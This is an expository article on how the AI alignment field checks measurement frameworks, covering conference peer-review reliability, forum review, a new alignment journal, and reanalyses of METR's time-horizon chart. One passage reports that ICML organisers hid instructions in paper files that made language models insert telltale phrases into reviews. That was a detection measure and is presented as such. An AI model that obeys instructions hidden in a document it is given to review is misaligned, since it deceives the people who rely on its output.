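# How the alignment field vets measurement frameworks published outside academic peer review

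## Measurement frameworks and the usual routes of review

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Its researchers need to measure, for example, how long a task a model can complete unaided, or whether a component inside a neural network represents a recognisable concept. Many of the measures they rely on first appeared as blog posts, preprints, lectures or code, without journal or conference review. Other researchers have since checked some of these measures closely and left others unchecked.

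Judging such a measure takes a few ideas from the theory of testing, which a hiring test can illustrate. Suppose an employer gives every applicant for a programming job ten problems to solve in an hour.

### The parts of a measurement framework

A measurement framework consists of a named property, a quantity said to track it, a procedure for computing the quantity, and a rule for interpreting the result. In the employer's test, the property is programming skill and the quantity is the number of problems solved. The procedure covers everything that affects that number, including which problems are set, which computer applicants use, and how the marker treats a program that works but runs slowly. The rule might be that anyone who solves seven or more problems counts as a skilled programmer. People who disagree about the test may disagree about any one of these parts, so it helps to identify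 which. For example, an applicant who complains of a broken keyboard disputes the procedure but may accept the rest.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides language model benchmarks in much the same way, into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. A language model is the kind of system behind a chatbot, and a benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing such systems. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim needs the most care, because a high score is decent evidence about school mathematics but weaker evidence about logical reasoning in general.

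Construct validity is how closely a number tracks the property it is named after. The employer's test has little of it if the applicants who do well are mainly fast typists or people who have practised this type of puzzle. One way to check is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several measures of one ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and that those correlations should separate that ability from different ones (discriminant validity). A programming test that correlates better with typing speed than with other programming tests lacks both.

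Reliability is a separate property, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same number. If an applicant solves seven problems on Monday and seven comparable ones on Thursday, the test is reliable, but it could still be measuring typing ability instead of the skill it was meant to measure.

Two further checks take little effort. A null control applies the measure where the property is known to be absent. The employer could give the test to people who have never programmed. If the problems are multiple-choice and some of these people score six by guessing, a six is weak evidence of programming skill. A baseline is a simpler or older method that the new measure must beat. If years of experience predict job performance just as well, the employer can drop the hour-long test.

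Other people can then check the employer's results in three ways, each of which catches different mistakes. In a reproduction, they run the original marking script on the original answers to see whether they get the same scores. This catches bugs and misreported figures, but not flaws in the test's design. In a reanalysis, they keep the answers but change the method, perhaps by giving hard problems more weight, to learn how much the ranking depended on the employer's choices. In a replication, they repeat the test with new applicants or new problems, which can expose a result that held only for the group the employer tested.

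### Four forms of release

How much an outsider can check depends on what the authors publish. A blog post usually gives the argument and a selection of results. A reader can test the reasoning, redo the arithmetic and ask the author questions, often within hours of publication. But unless the post links to data, the reader has to take the numbers on trust. The author can also change the text later.

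A preprint is a paper that its authors share publicly, usually on the archive arXiv, before or without peer review. It normally explains the methods in more detail than a post does. The archive keeps every version, so readers can see what the authors changed after criticism. A preprint also looks like a reviewed paper, which can mislead people outside the field.

Lecture series are less common. They suit work that rests on unfamiliar mathematics, because a viewer can follow the definitions and derivations step by step. The exact claim is harder to identify, since a speaker may state it more loosely in a later lecture.

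Open-source code shows what was computed, including settings that no written account mentions. If the data is also released, others can reproduce the results, and anyone with a suitable model can add a null control or a baseline. But code does not establish construct validity, since a function called "skill_score" returns a number whether or not it measures skill.

### What peer review involves, and why alignment researchers skip it

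In peer review, specialists who had no part in the work read it and advise on whether to publish it. At a journal, an editor picks the specialists, and the authors may revise the manuscript several times. Machine learning relies more on conferences, which review full papers on a fixed timetable. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 round at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. Authors had submitted 9,122 papers by 28 May. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read them without seeing the authors' names, and by early August nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Authors had a week to respond before the reviewers discussed the papers. Area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, then recommended decisions, and authors learned the outcome on 28 September.

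Reviewers in this system judge a written account, and sometimes only part of it. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, required reviewers in its 2026 round to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices or supplementary material (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Papers that introduce a new measure often put the details of the procedure in those pages.

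Alignment researchers give several reasons for avoiding academic peer review. Even a quick review at an established venue takes about four months, and a measure of current models can be out of date by then. Few reviewers there know the alignment literature, so their reports tend to focus on side issues. Independent researchers may also lack the practice in writing conference papers that doctoral students get in their first years. Alignment researchers therefore publish where their colleagues already read, often on forums where members vote and comment, and some are setting up a journal for the field.

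It is tempting to think that a conference's approval would have settled whether a given measure is sound. Several studies bear on that.

### The benchmarks that reviewers approved

Bean and colleagues examined measures that had already passed review. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search left 2,189 articles on language-model benchmarks, and automatic screening cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those 522, kept 445 and recorded how each one defined, measured and interpreted its subject.

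Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. This was a particular problem for alignment benchmarks, which are often meant to measure qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew their tasks only from datasets that were easy to get. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and about a third compared the models with a human baseline.

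Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This may be the most telling figure, because a reviewer needs no special knowledge of the subject to ask for error bars. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead would hold in a second run.

The percentages rest on judgement. When the team coded 46 of the articles twice, agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without formal review, so Bean and colleagues do not compare reviewed with unreviewed work. Unreviewed measures could well be worse. The study does establish that work with weak construct validity often passes review at the best-regarded conferences.

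### When two committees read the same paper

A conference's decision to accept or reject a paper is a kind of measurement. The property is the paper's quality, the quantity is roughly the reviewers' average score, and the rule is a cut-off for acceptance. Researchers can therefore test the decision's reliability by giving the same paper to two committees and comparing the results.

NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers separately. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference in 2014, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed that year on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found disagreement on 203, or 23%. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees that accepted papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 of the papers, or about 35%.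 The real committees did better than chance, though by less than many people had expected. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Some of this comes from close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated neighbouring borderline recommendations as agreement, the 2021 figure fell to 16%.

Cortes and Lawrence attributed the rest to differences of opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of a paper's quality as all its reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's particular view of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so the shared component accounts for almost exactly half of the variance once harshness is removed. To test validity, they used citations seven years later as a measure of a paper's worth, while admitting that the measure was flawed. Scores and citations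 were essentially unrelated among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05) but were related among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had identified poor papers well but had been poor at identifying good ones. They warned against pursuing agreement for its own sake, since two committees that chose papers by the length of the reference list would agree very well.

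Whether reliability has fallen since then depends on which scores are used. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a model to the ratings that reviewers at a third large conference, ICLR, gave before any discussion. They then simulated a second run of each year's selection with fresh reviewers. In the second run, 56% of the papers accepted for 2023 were accepted again, compared with 47% for 2027, when more than 40,000 papers were reviewed. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used final scores for 2017 to 2025, estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, and found no robust trend. The two results are compatible, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores. Their simulations suggest that discussion can bring reviewers' scores closer together without leading them to choose better papers.

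### Reviews written with AI

A further complication since 2025 is that software writes many of the reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a commercial detector over the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector, so the figure deserves some caution, but as a control Emi also ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and it labelled none as fully AI-generated. The control is a weak test of a harder case, human reviews polished by a language model, because the 2022 reviews can hardly have included many. Kim and colleagues cite a study of five detectors in which such reviews were often classed as machine-written.

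According to ICLR (2026), the conference's organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The organisers did not treat a flag as proof, but the chairs took it into account when judging the quality of a review.

ICML went further and compared two policies on AI use in reviewing. Among papers whose authors allowed some AI use, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers under a total ban and left 15,191 under a looser policy, which allowed AI for understanding a paper and polishing a review but not for judging the work. Many reviewers broke the ban, and 22.5% of those under it admitted in a later survey that they had used a language model. A detector classed only about half of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers' files that made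 language models insert telltale phrases into reviews. These phrases exposed 398 reviewers, and the organisers rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

Yet the policy made almost no difference to outcomes. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores differed by a hundredth of a point. Reviewers behaved differently under the two policies, so Kim and colleagues doubt that outcomes were similar simply because reviewers disobeyed the ban. But they measured review quality by area chairs' ratings and did not test whether either group found more of the papers' errors.

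### Whether reviewers catch errors

Direct tests of that are rarer, and most are small. In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published articles to the journals that had printed them, with invented, less prestigious affiliations. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised the work. Nine articles went on to review, and eight of those were rejected, mostly for serious faults of method. Either the first reviewers had missed those faults, or the second set had found fault because the affiliations were less prestigious.

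Kim and colleagues mention a more recent test at a major machine-learning conference, in which one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that experimenters had planted. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment also hints that reviewers miss flaws. The organisers planned to accept any paper that either committee had recommended unless it had a fatal flaw, and they rejected four recommended papers for that reason. In two further cases the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal. These six were among 203 disputed papers, so most of the disagreement was probably about merit rather than soundness.

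AI reviewers may do better than human ones. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, organisers added an AI review to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which participants preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But they also cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. A preference for a review is also weaker evidence of its quality than the number of planted errors it catches.

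A narrow check catches some errors better than a general reading does. More than 100 invented citations got past the reviewers of one leading AI conference, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. In 2026, ICLR's organisers checked for invented citations with software that compared every reference against bibliographic databases and a web search. The software raised many false alarms, such as for foreign titles that authors had translated into English, so the organisers rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it.

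## Review on the forums, and the plan for an alignment journal

The founders of the Alignment Forum opened a trial version of the site in July 2018 and launched it officially that October, replacing an older forum for mathematical work on AI agents. In their announcement, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that with the internet they expected a forum to offer faster and fuller peer review.

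Forum review is faster than academic peer review, but whether it is also more thorough depends on who reads a post and whether they check its details or only argue about its conclusion.

### What happens to a post

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger public forum where anyone can register. Moderators screen newcomers' first posts on LessWrong, partly to keep out text written by chatbots. Nonmembers can publish on LessWrong, and the moderators may promote their posts to the Alignment Forum.

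Readers then vote and comment. The votes add up to a post's karma, and votes from users with high karma count for more. A post that appears on both sites has two scores, one from LessWrong users in general and one from Alignment Forum members. Moderators also curate a few posts, which brings them many more readers. A post can do well at all of these steps without anyone checking its calculations.

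The forums' most formal check is LessWrong's annual review, which begins each December and covers posts from the previous calendar year. Users nominate posts by voting for them, write reviews of them, and then vote again to rank them. The delay is deliberate, because after a year or more people can see which ideas turned out to be useful. But a post from January waits almost two years, and by then other researchers may have based a lot of work on a faulty measure.

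Until voters score a post's truth separately from other considerations, a low rank in the final vote does not show whether the post contains a mistake. In the first review, which covered 2018, one voter marked an essay down heavily and later explained that its author's conduct had mattered more than its content. An organiser replied that the voter had done nothing wrong, since the system had combined every consideration in a single vote. The organiser wanted the next review to separate truth, usefulness and effects on the community's reputation.

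*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is a recent example of these signals together. The post was adapted from an essay first written for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A year later it had karma of 416 on LessWrong and 137 on the Alignment Forum, with 100 comments, and moderators had curated it. A prediction market still gave it only a 25% chance of finishing in the top fifty of the review for 2025. The acknowledgments list 19 people who discussed or commented on the essay before publication. That may well have been its most careful review, but readers cannot see what any of the 19 objected to.

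### Where the attention goes

Few posts get close to 100 comments. In December 2022, for example, a critique of other researchers' alignment plans had 81 comments after five months, a research agenda had two after two months, and a post on why research into the science of deep learning might matter had none after 19 days.

A two-part work on the mathematics of bargaining makes a better comparison, because both parts had the same author and subject and appeared at roughly the same time. Comments fell by about 70%, from 38 on the first part to 11 on the second, while karma fell by only about 40%, from 204 to 120. Apparently many readers were willing to vote for the second part but had nothing to say about it. This handful of posts is not a proper sample, but it suggests that karma is a poor guide to how closely anyone has read a technical argument.

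The complaint continued into autumn 2026, when the LessWrong user Q Home wrote in *Q Home's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2022, that too few people discuss "non-prosaic" alignment ideas, roughly those that do not assume future AI will resemble today's systems. Q Home proposed that LessWrong pay people to discuss them.

Some researchers worry that forum voting could sustain a mistaken idea of good research for years. Votes from high-karma users carry more weight, so work that established members like rises, and its authors gain the standing to judge later work.

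### Reviews on request

One remedy is to ask specific people to read particular posts. Shimi, Collman and Perret did this in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to get a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. For their first two reviews, they asked people what they wanted reviewed. This is a sensible way to find willing authors, but it probably misses the posts that most need checking, because authors who suspect a weakness in their post have little reason to volunteer.

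One reader questioned whether the reviews should have been public. The reader argued that academic review is usually confidential, and that some authors, including very accomplished ones, already avoided posting for fear of damaging their reputations. A public review on a forum could be worse than one on a conference website, because an author's friends will actually read it. Forums are also useful for sharing unfinished ideas, and people might stop sharing them if they risked a long, critical review.

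A member of the project replied that anyone who publishes on an open forum for researchers should expect a thoughtful review, and would probably value it. The team agreed to routinely tell authors in advance. The critic also wanted the team to ask permission, which would protect authors' feelings but let the author of a flawed but popular measure prevent a review. A possible compromise is to ask permission only for work that its author has labelled as rough.

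The project did not become a permanent service. In late 2022, LessWrong's organisers were still hearing from many people who wanted more review in the field. *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* invited those people to practise by reviewing alignment posts from 2021 as part of LessWrong's annual review. Its author, one of the organisers, called the annual review a test bed and a "bandaid".

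### Would forum reviewers check the details?

Several researchers doubted that the practice would help. One of the forum's most active reviewers had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated points without arguing for them. But this reviewer said that reviewers could fix the problem only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. The reviewer expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing at all and to say little about its details. Forum commenters already rarely engaged with details, and the typical commenter did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine-learning paper.

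One reply was that a reviewer does not need to be better than the author, only to make different mistakes. This seems right, since an economist who could never have designed a new measure of AI capability may still notice that its error bars are too narrow. The sceptic accepted the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch much.

Another participant proposed splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the work matters and one on its methods. Academic reviewers focus mostly on methods, while forum commenters often discuss whether the work matters. The split would at least make it obvious when a reviewer had left the methods part blank.

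An organiser asked the sceptics why they did not write the missing reviews themselves, since they thought they could see the faults. The reason was mainly the effort involved. One sceptic had written several detailed technical reviews as comments in the previous six months, but doubted that they were worth much to anyone except the authors. The sceptic also gave private feedback on papers, and guessed that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because the review would have to meet a higher standard and make sense to readers with very different backgrounds. If that is typical, much of the field's best criticism never reaches the people who use the work.

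Others thought existing habits were good enough, because alignment researchers already send drafts to their peers. The objection is that people tend to choose reviewers who think as they do. Criticism from anyone else is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use, so authors ask for too little of it.

An earlier argument was about who would do the judging. After the first annual review, the organisers considered ranking all alignment research, including work published elsewhere. A researcher at CHAI, an alignment centre at Berkeley, objected that the forum did not represent the field. By the researcher's count, only two people from CHAI really took part, along with one from OpenAI's safety team of more than ten and one from DeepMind. The researcher also argued that the two main camps in alignment saw little value in each other's work, so their ratings of it would mean little, yet newcomers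 would trust an official ranking far more than a stray comment. A defender of the idea replied that one camp's list of the best work could still be useful, for instance by pointing its members to a good paper from DeepMind.

This objection is strong against rankings but weaker against error-checking, because two people who disagree about whether a measure is worth having can still agree that its code has a bug. None of the participants had firm evidence on how many errors forum readers catch. Planting errors and counting how many readers catch, as experimenters have done with academic reviewers, would tell us more than further debate.

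### A journal that pays its reviewers

Paid review came up in the same 2022 discussion. One researcher was considering a journal that would reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. Earlier proposals had not produced a journal, but in early 2026 a group led by managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced one.

In April, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues followed with a plan, *An Alignment Journal*. They thought that preprints and forum posts spread extremely quickly and a few attract deep scrutiny. The rest often get no thorough expert review, because everyone looks at the same popular work and universities give experts no credit for informal criticism. The editors therefore treat expert attention as the scarce resource and propose to pay for it.

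Under the first version of the pay scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, with that total doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would earn another $100 for each week they finished before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a summary. An adequate review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $100 + $400 + $100 = $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The editors expected to spend about $3,000 a paper, a small amount compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce.

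They had already tried smaller payments for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. A useful review earned $200, an excellent one $400, and the summary another $100, for a total of about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. It is hard to tell whether the money made the first reports prompt, because the conference also had deadlines. A reviewer may also suspect that the editor pays more for a favourable verdict, and many government researchers cannot accept the fee.

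The summary may be the more useful innovation. Journal readers normally learn only that a paper was accepted, not what doubts the reviewers had. Here, one reviewer writes a few paragraphs for prospective readers, covering what the paper does, how it relates to earlier work and where it is weak. At the 2025 conference, for example, one paper modelled how general abilities might appear suddenly as an AI system grows. The reviewer warned in the summary that nothing in the model learns, that the paper does not explain the sudden jump, and that nobody knows which values of the model's parameters are realistic. The author had mentioned none of this in the abstract. The editors had feared quarrels over such summaries, but there were very few.

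Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the journal accepts the paper, their names normally become public. If not, the discussion stays confidential unless the authors choose to release it, although reviewers may publish their own comments. This confidentiality is a weakness for vetting measures. The journal requires every submission to be available as a preprint, so a measure that reviewers found to be broken could stay online with no public record of what they had found. Readers could see only that the journal had considered the paper and never published it.

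The editors also want better-matched reviewers, so they list submissions publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review one. In October, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which serves a neighbouring field, switched to year-round submissions for a similar reason. Its editors had found that reviewing all papers in one annual batch tended to match reviewers to papers by availability instead of expertise.

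### The use of AI in the journal's reviews

Conferences have struggled to enforce limits on AI use, and the Alignment Journal plans to set very few. Under its draft policy, authors, editors and reviewers may use any tool, but they are responsible for every claim they make. Repeating a chatbot's mistake would be as serious as repeating a colleague's. Reviewers must also disclose whether they used AI.

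The journal's own tools would do narrower jobs. One looks for reviewers in neighbouring fields, where a bad suggestion does little harm because the editor ignores it. Another checks new submissions for mistakes that an editor can verify quickly. The editors may also buy a report on each paper from a commercial AI reviewing service, at roughly $30 to $50. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that a single AI report did not shape the whole discussion.

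It is unclear how good these services are. The editors knew of no independent study that had systematically compared them with one another or with human reviewers. The Unjournal, a group that organises public evaluations of research, has early results for general-purpose models. Across a few dozen papers, overall ratings from the strongest models it tested agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. The uncertainty is large, and agreement on a rating is weak evidence that either reviewer found the errors.

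### What the journal will not review

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper. The journal has eight senior editors, seven advisers and philanthropic funding for its first year. At that point its website listed four papers under review. The editors had filled three of the nine reviewer places, and two papers had no reviewer yet. It is too early to count this as a failure, but it suggests that money alone will not produce experts quickly. By 8 November, the announcement had 89 karma and no comments on LessWrong.

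The journal's scope matters more for measurement frameworks. According to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel and Scope* (2026), submissions should make claims that would still matter if one deleted "any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems qualify, as do conceptual arguments precise enough to be wrong. The editors will normally decline benchmark papers without sending them for review. They will also decline evaluations of what AI systems can do, or tend to do, unless these include a theoretical or conceptual advance, and studies of a model's internals that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

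Those rules exclude a large share of the measures that alignment researchers use. For example, a new score for how long a task a model can complete would need a theory attached, and many useful scores have none. The editors chose these rules because they see theoretical work as the part of the field that conferences serve worst. But as the last section showed, conferences often accept benchmarks with weak construct validity, so they may not serve benchmark papers well either.

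Criticism has a better chance, because the editors say they would like more negative results, including refutations of published work and counterexamples to claimed guarantees. Someone could submit a proof that a measure cannot track its property, for example. Repeating the original experiment on newer models and getting a different answer might be harder to publish, because when the team announced the journal it had no plans to support replications of empirical work. One member of the team thought replications mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences.

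### The Unjournal and Toby Ord's charts

Unlike a journal, The Unjournal evaluates work that is already public and leaves the authors free to publish it elsewhere. Its *Research candidates for evaluation* lists economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy research as its main fields. The Unjournal uses AI to help score how much a piece would benefit from evaluation, but its staff make the final choice. In April 2026 the staff asked their network whether to do more on AI and whether to evaluate one particular blog post.

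The post was *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which the philosopher Toby Ord had published in October 2025. AI companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful answers. Ord compared how much extra computing power each kind of training needs for a given improvement. The companies' charts lacked some of the numbers on their axes, so he estimated the slopes by eye. He inferred that reinforcement learning was far less efficient than pre-training and might be close to an "effective limit".

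An argument of this kind needs checking because a small error in a slope can cause a very large error in the estimated computing power. Such charts usually show computing power on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. Suppose a model gains five points per step. A gain of 20 points then takes four steps, or 10,000 times the computing power. If the true slope is four points per step, the same gain takes five steps, or 100,000 times the computing power.

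According to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), nobody had independently checked Ord's calculations after six months. A week of discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in February had made the post better known but had not led to an audit. Meanwhile, other researchers had published new evidence, including signs that different training methods could move the apparent limit. Evidently, even a prominent post on a question with a great deal of money at stake may not have its arithmetic checked.

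The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026) collects nine replies. One respondent wrote that the time for evaluating Ord's post had passed, and two others were undecided. Uma Kalkar thought a careful evaluation would still be useful because the evidence had become messier and Ord had since moved his predictions to 2027 and later. David Manheim, one of the undecided, had already published a critique of Ord's argument, which shows how few independent reviewers there can be.

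The respondents had more suggestions for speeding up review. Manheim suggested inviting several reviewers and publishing as soon as one had finished. He also wanted quick reviews of documents that never go to a journal, such as think-tank reports and model cards, in which AI companies describe their new systems. Lorenzo Pacchiardi proposed booking reviewers' time before choosing a paper, and asking each of them to check one crucial claim in about an hour. That would be enough time to re-measure a slope on a chart, but not to decide whether the chart measures the right thing. Kalkar cautioned that automating more of the process could lower its quality.

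Asking Ord was the most informative step. He replied on 29 April that he would welcome a more formal analysis, since his own had been very quick. He also stated his position more exactly than he had in public. He thought that about 60% of the speed of progress in the years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from added computing power and 40% from everything else. If about half of the computing contribution disappeared, progress would continue at 30 + 40 = 70% of its former speed, unless something new made up the difference. This claim was much milder than the one many readers had taken from the post, and a reviewer who checked only the slopes would not have discovered it.

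The Unjournal's staff thought the reply reopened the case for an evaluation. Most respondents who addressed the matter still opposed expanding into technical AI safety, and one cited the Alignment Journal as a reason. But the Alignment Journal turns away most benchmarks and capability evaluations, so a new measure of that kind released as a blog post currently has no obvious place at either the Unjournal or the Alignment Journal.

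## METR's time horizon and its public reanalyses

Toby Ord's charts went six months without an audit, while METR's better-known chart of AI time horizons has had many. The time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, released the chart in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a preprint, describes the method, and METR also put its code and results online. Over the next twenty months, forum users, academic statisticians and METR's own staff reworked almost every step of the calculation.

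### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI systems' ability to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, contractors with about five years of relevant experience attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

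An AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The statistician Alex Barry gives the formula in a METR research note. In a slightly simpler form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

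P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each model has its own h and β, and the software picks the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

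If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is much shorter. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power of 1/0.6 is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in which tasks a user could safely hand over.

A model can succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

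Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. In March 2025 the line showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019, and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached 59 minutes. When METR announced *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that models could not yet reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the trend's relation to real-world impact was unclear.

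### Fourteen tasks

In December 2025, the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out how little data lay behind that year's results. The best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range that included only 14 of METR's tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed around 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon was under an hour because it had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. There were only six tasks in that longer range, most of them cybersecurity contests, so one or two more passes could change a horizon substantially. METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, so an AI company could train on similar ones, whether or not it meant to influence the chart.

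shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve had produced the exponential trend. As a test, shash42 ignored the results on individual tasks, kept only each model's overall accuracy, fixed the slope at 0.7 and still recovered the trend.

In the comments, a METR employee replaced the logistic with a cruder curve and still found exponential growth. Another commenter had estimated the horizons with local regression, which does not assume any overall shape, and found wider error bars but a similar trend. The employee attributed the exponential trend to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly over a scale of doublings while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. If a test has equal numbers of one-hour, two-hour and four-hour tasks, each further group a model masters doubles its horizon. shash42 accepted that the choice of curve probably did not matter.

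Another commenter raised a harder problem that follows from this explanation. The models o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75% overall, but Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly three times the horizon of o3. The gain looks modest in scores but dramatic in horizons. Rerunning the code can't settle which scale is closer to the truth, because that depends on how much harder a task becomes for an AI when it takes a person twice as long.

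### One author's list of limitations

Thomas Kwa, one of the preprint's main authors, agreed with shash42 that the small number of tasks was among the worst problems, and published his own list of problems in a METR research note. He thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements. METR had estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

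Several of his points concern how to interpret the time horizon. Models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks. Doubling a model's horizon does not double the work it can take over, because its failures become more complicated and take people longer to fix. Some jobs need success rates of 98% or more, but measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, which is more than METR had across all lengths.

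Using the ordinary mean would have raised the average human task times by about 25%. METR also ignored failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after eight hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

Kwa still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, and by the projection that horizons would reach a month of working time in about 2030. Errors in individual horizons hardly affect either. The line from GPT-2's horizon in 2019 to several hours is almost equally steep whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds. But he passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that the times for most of the longest tasks were only estimates. If these were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

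### Who the humans were

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argued that METR's data on human completion times were too poor to support any conclusion. He found from the two preprints that METR had recruited its 140 engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 97 tasks that supplied most of the chart's data had about three successful attempts each. METR also paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. It offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus.

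His strongest evidence came from METR's own appendix. On a set of real problems from METR's codebase, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If the same held across the whole suite, a "five-hour" task might take a professional who already knew the context an hour or less. METR in effect addresses this on its results page, which describes the horizon in terms of someone with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. The gap is therefore more a question of interpretation than a mistake, though a reader who sees only "how long the task takes humans" would not guess that it means humans with little context.

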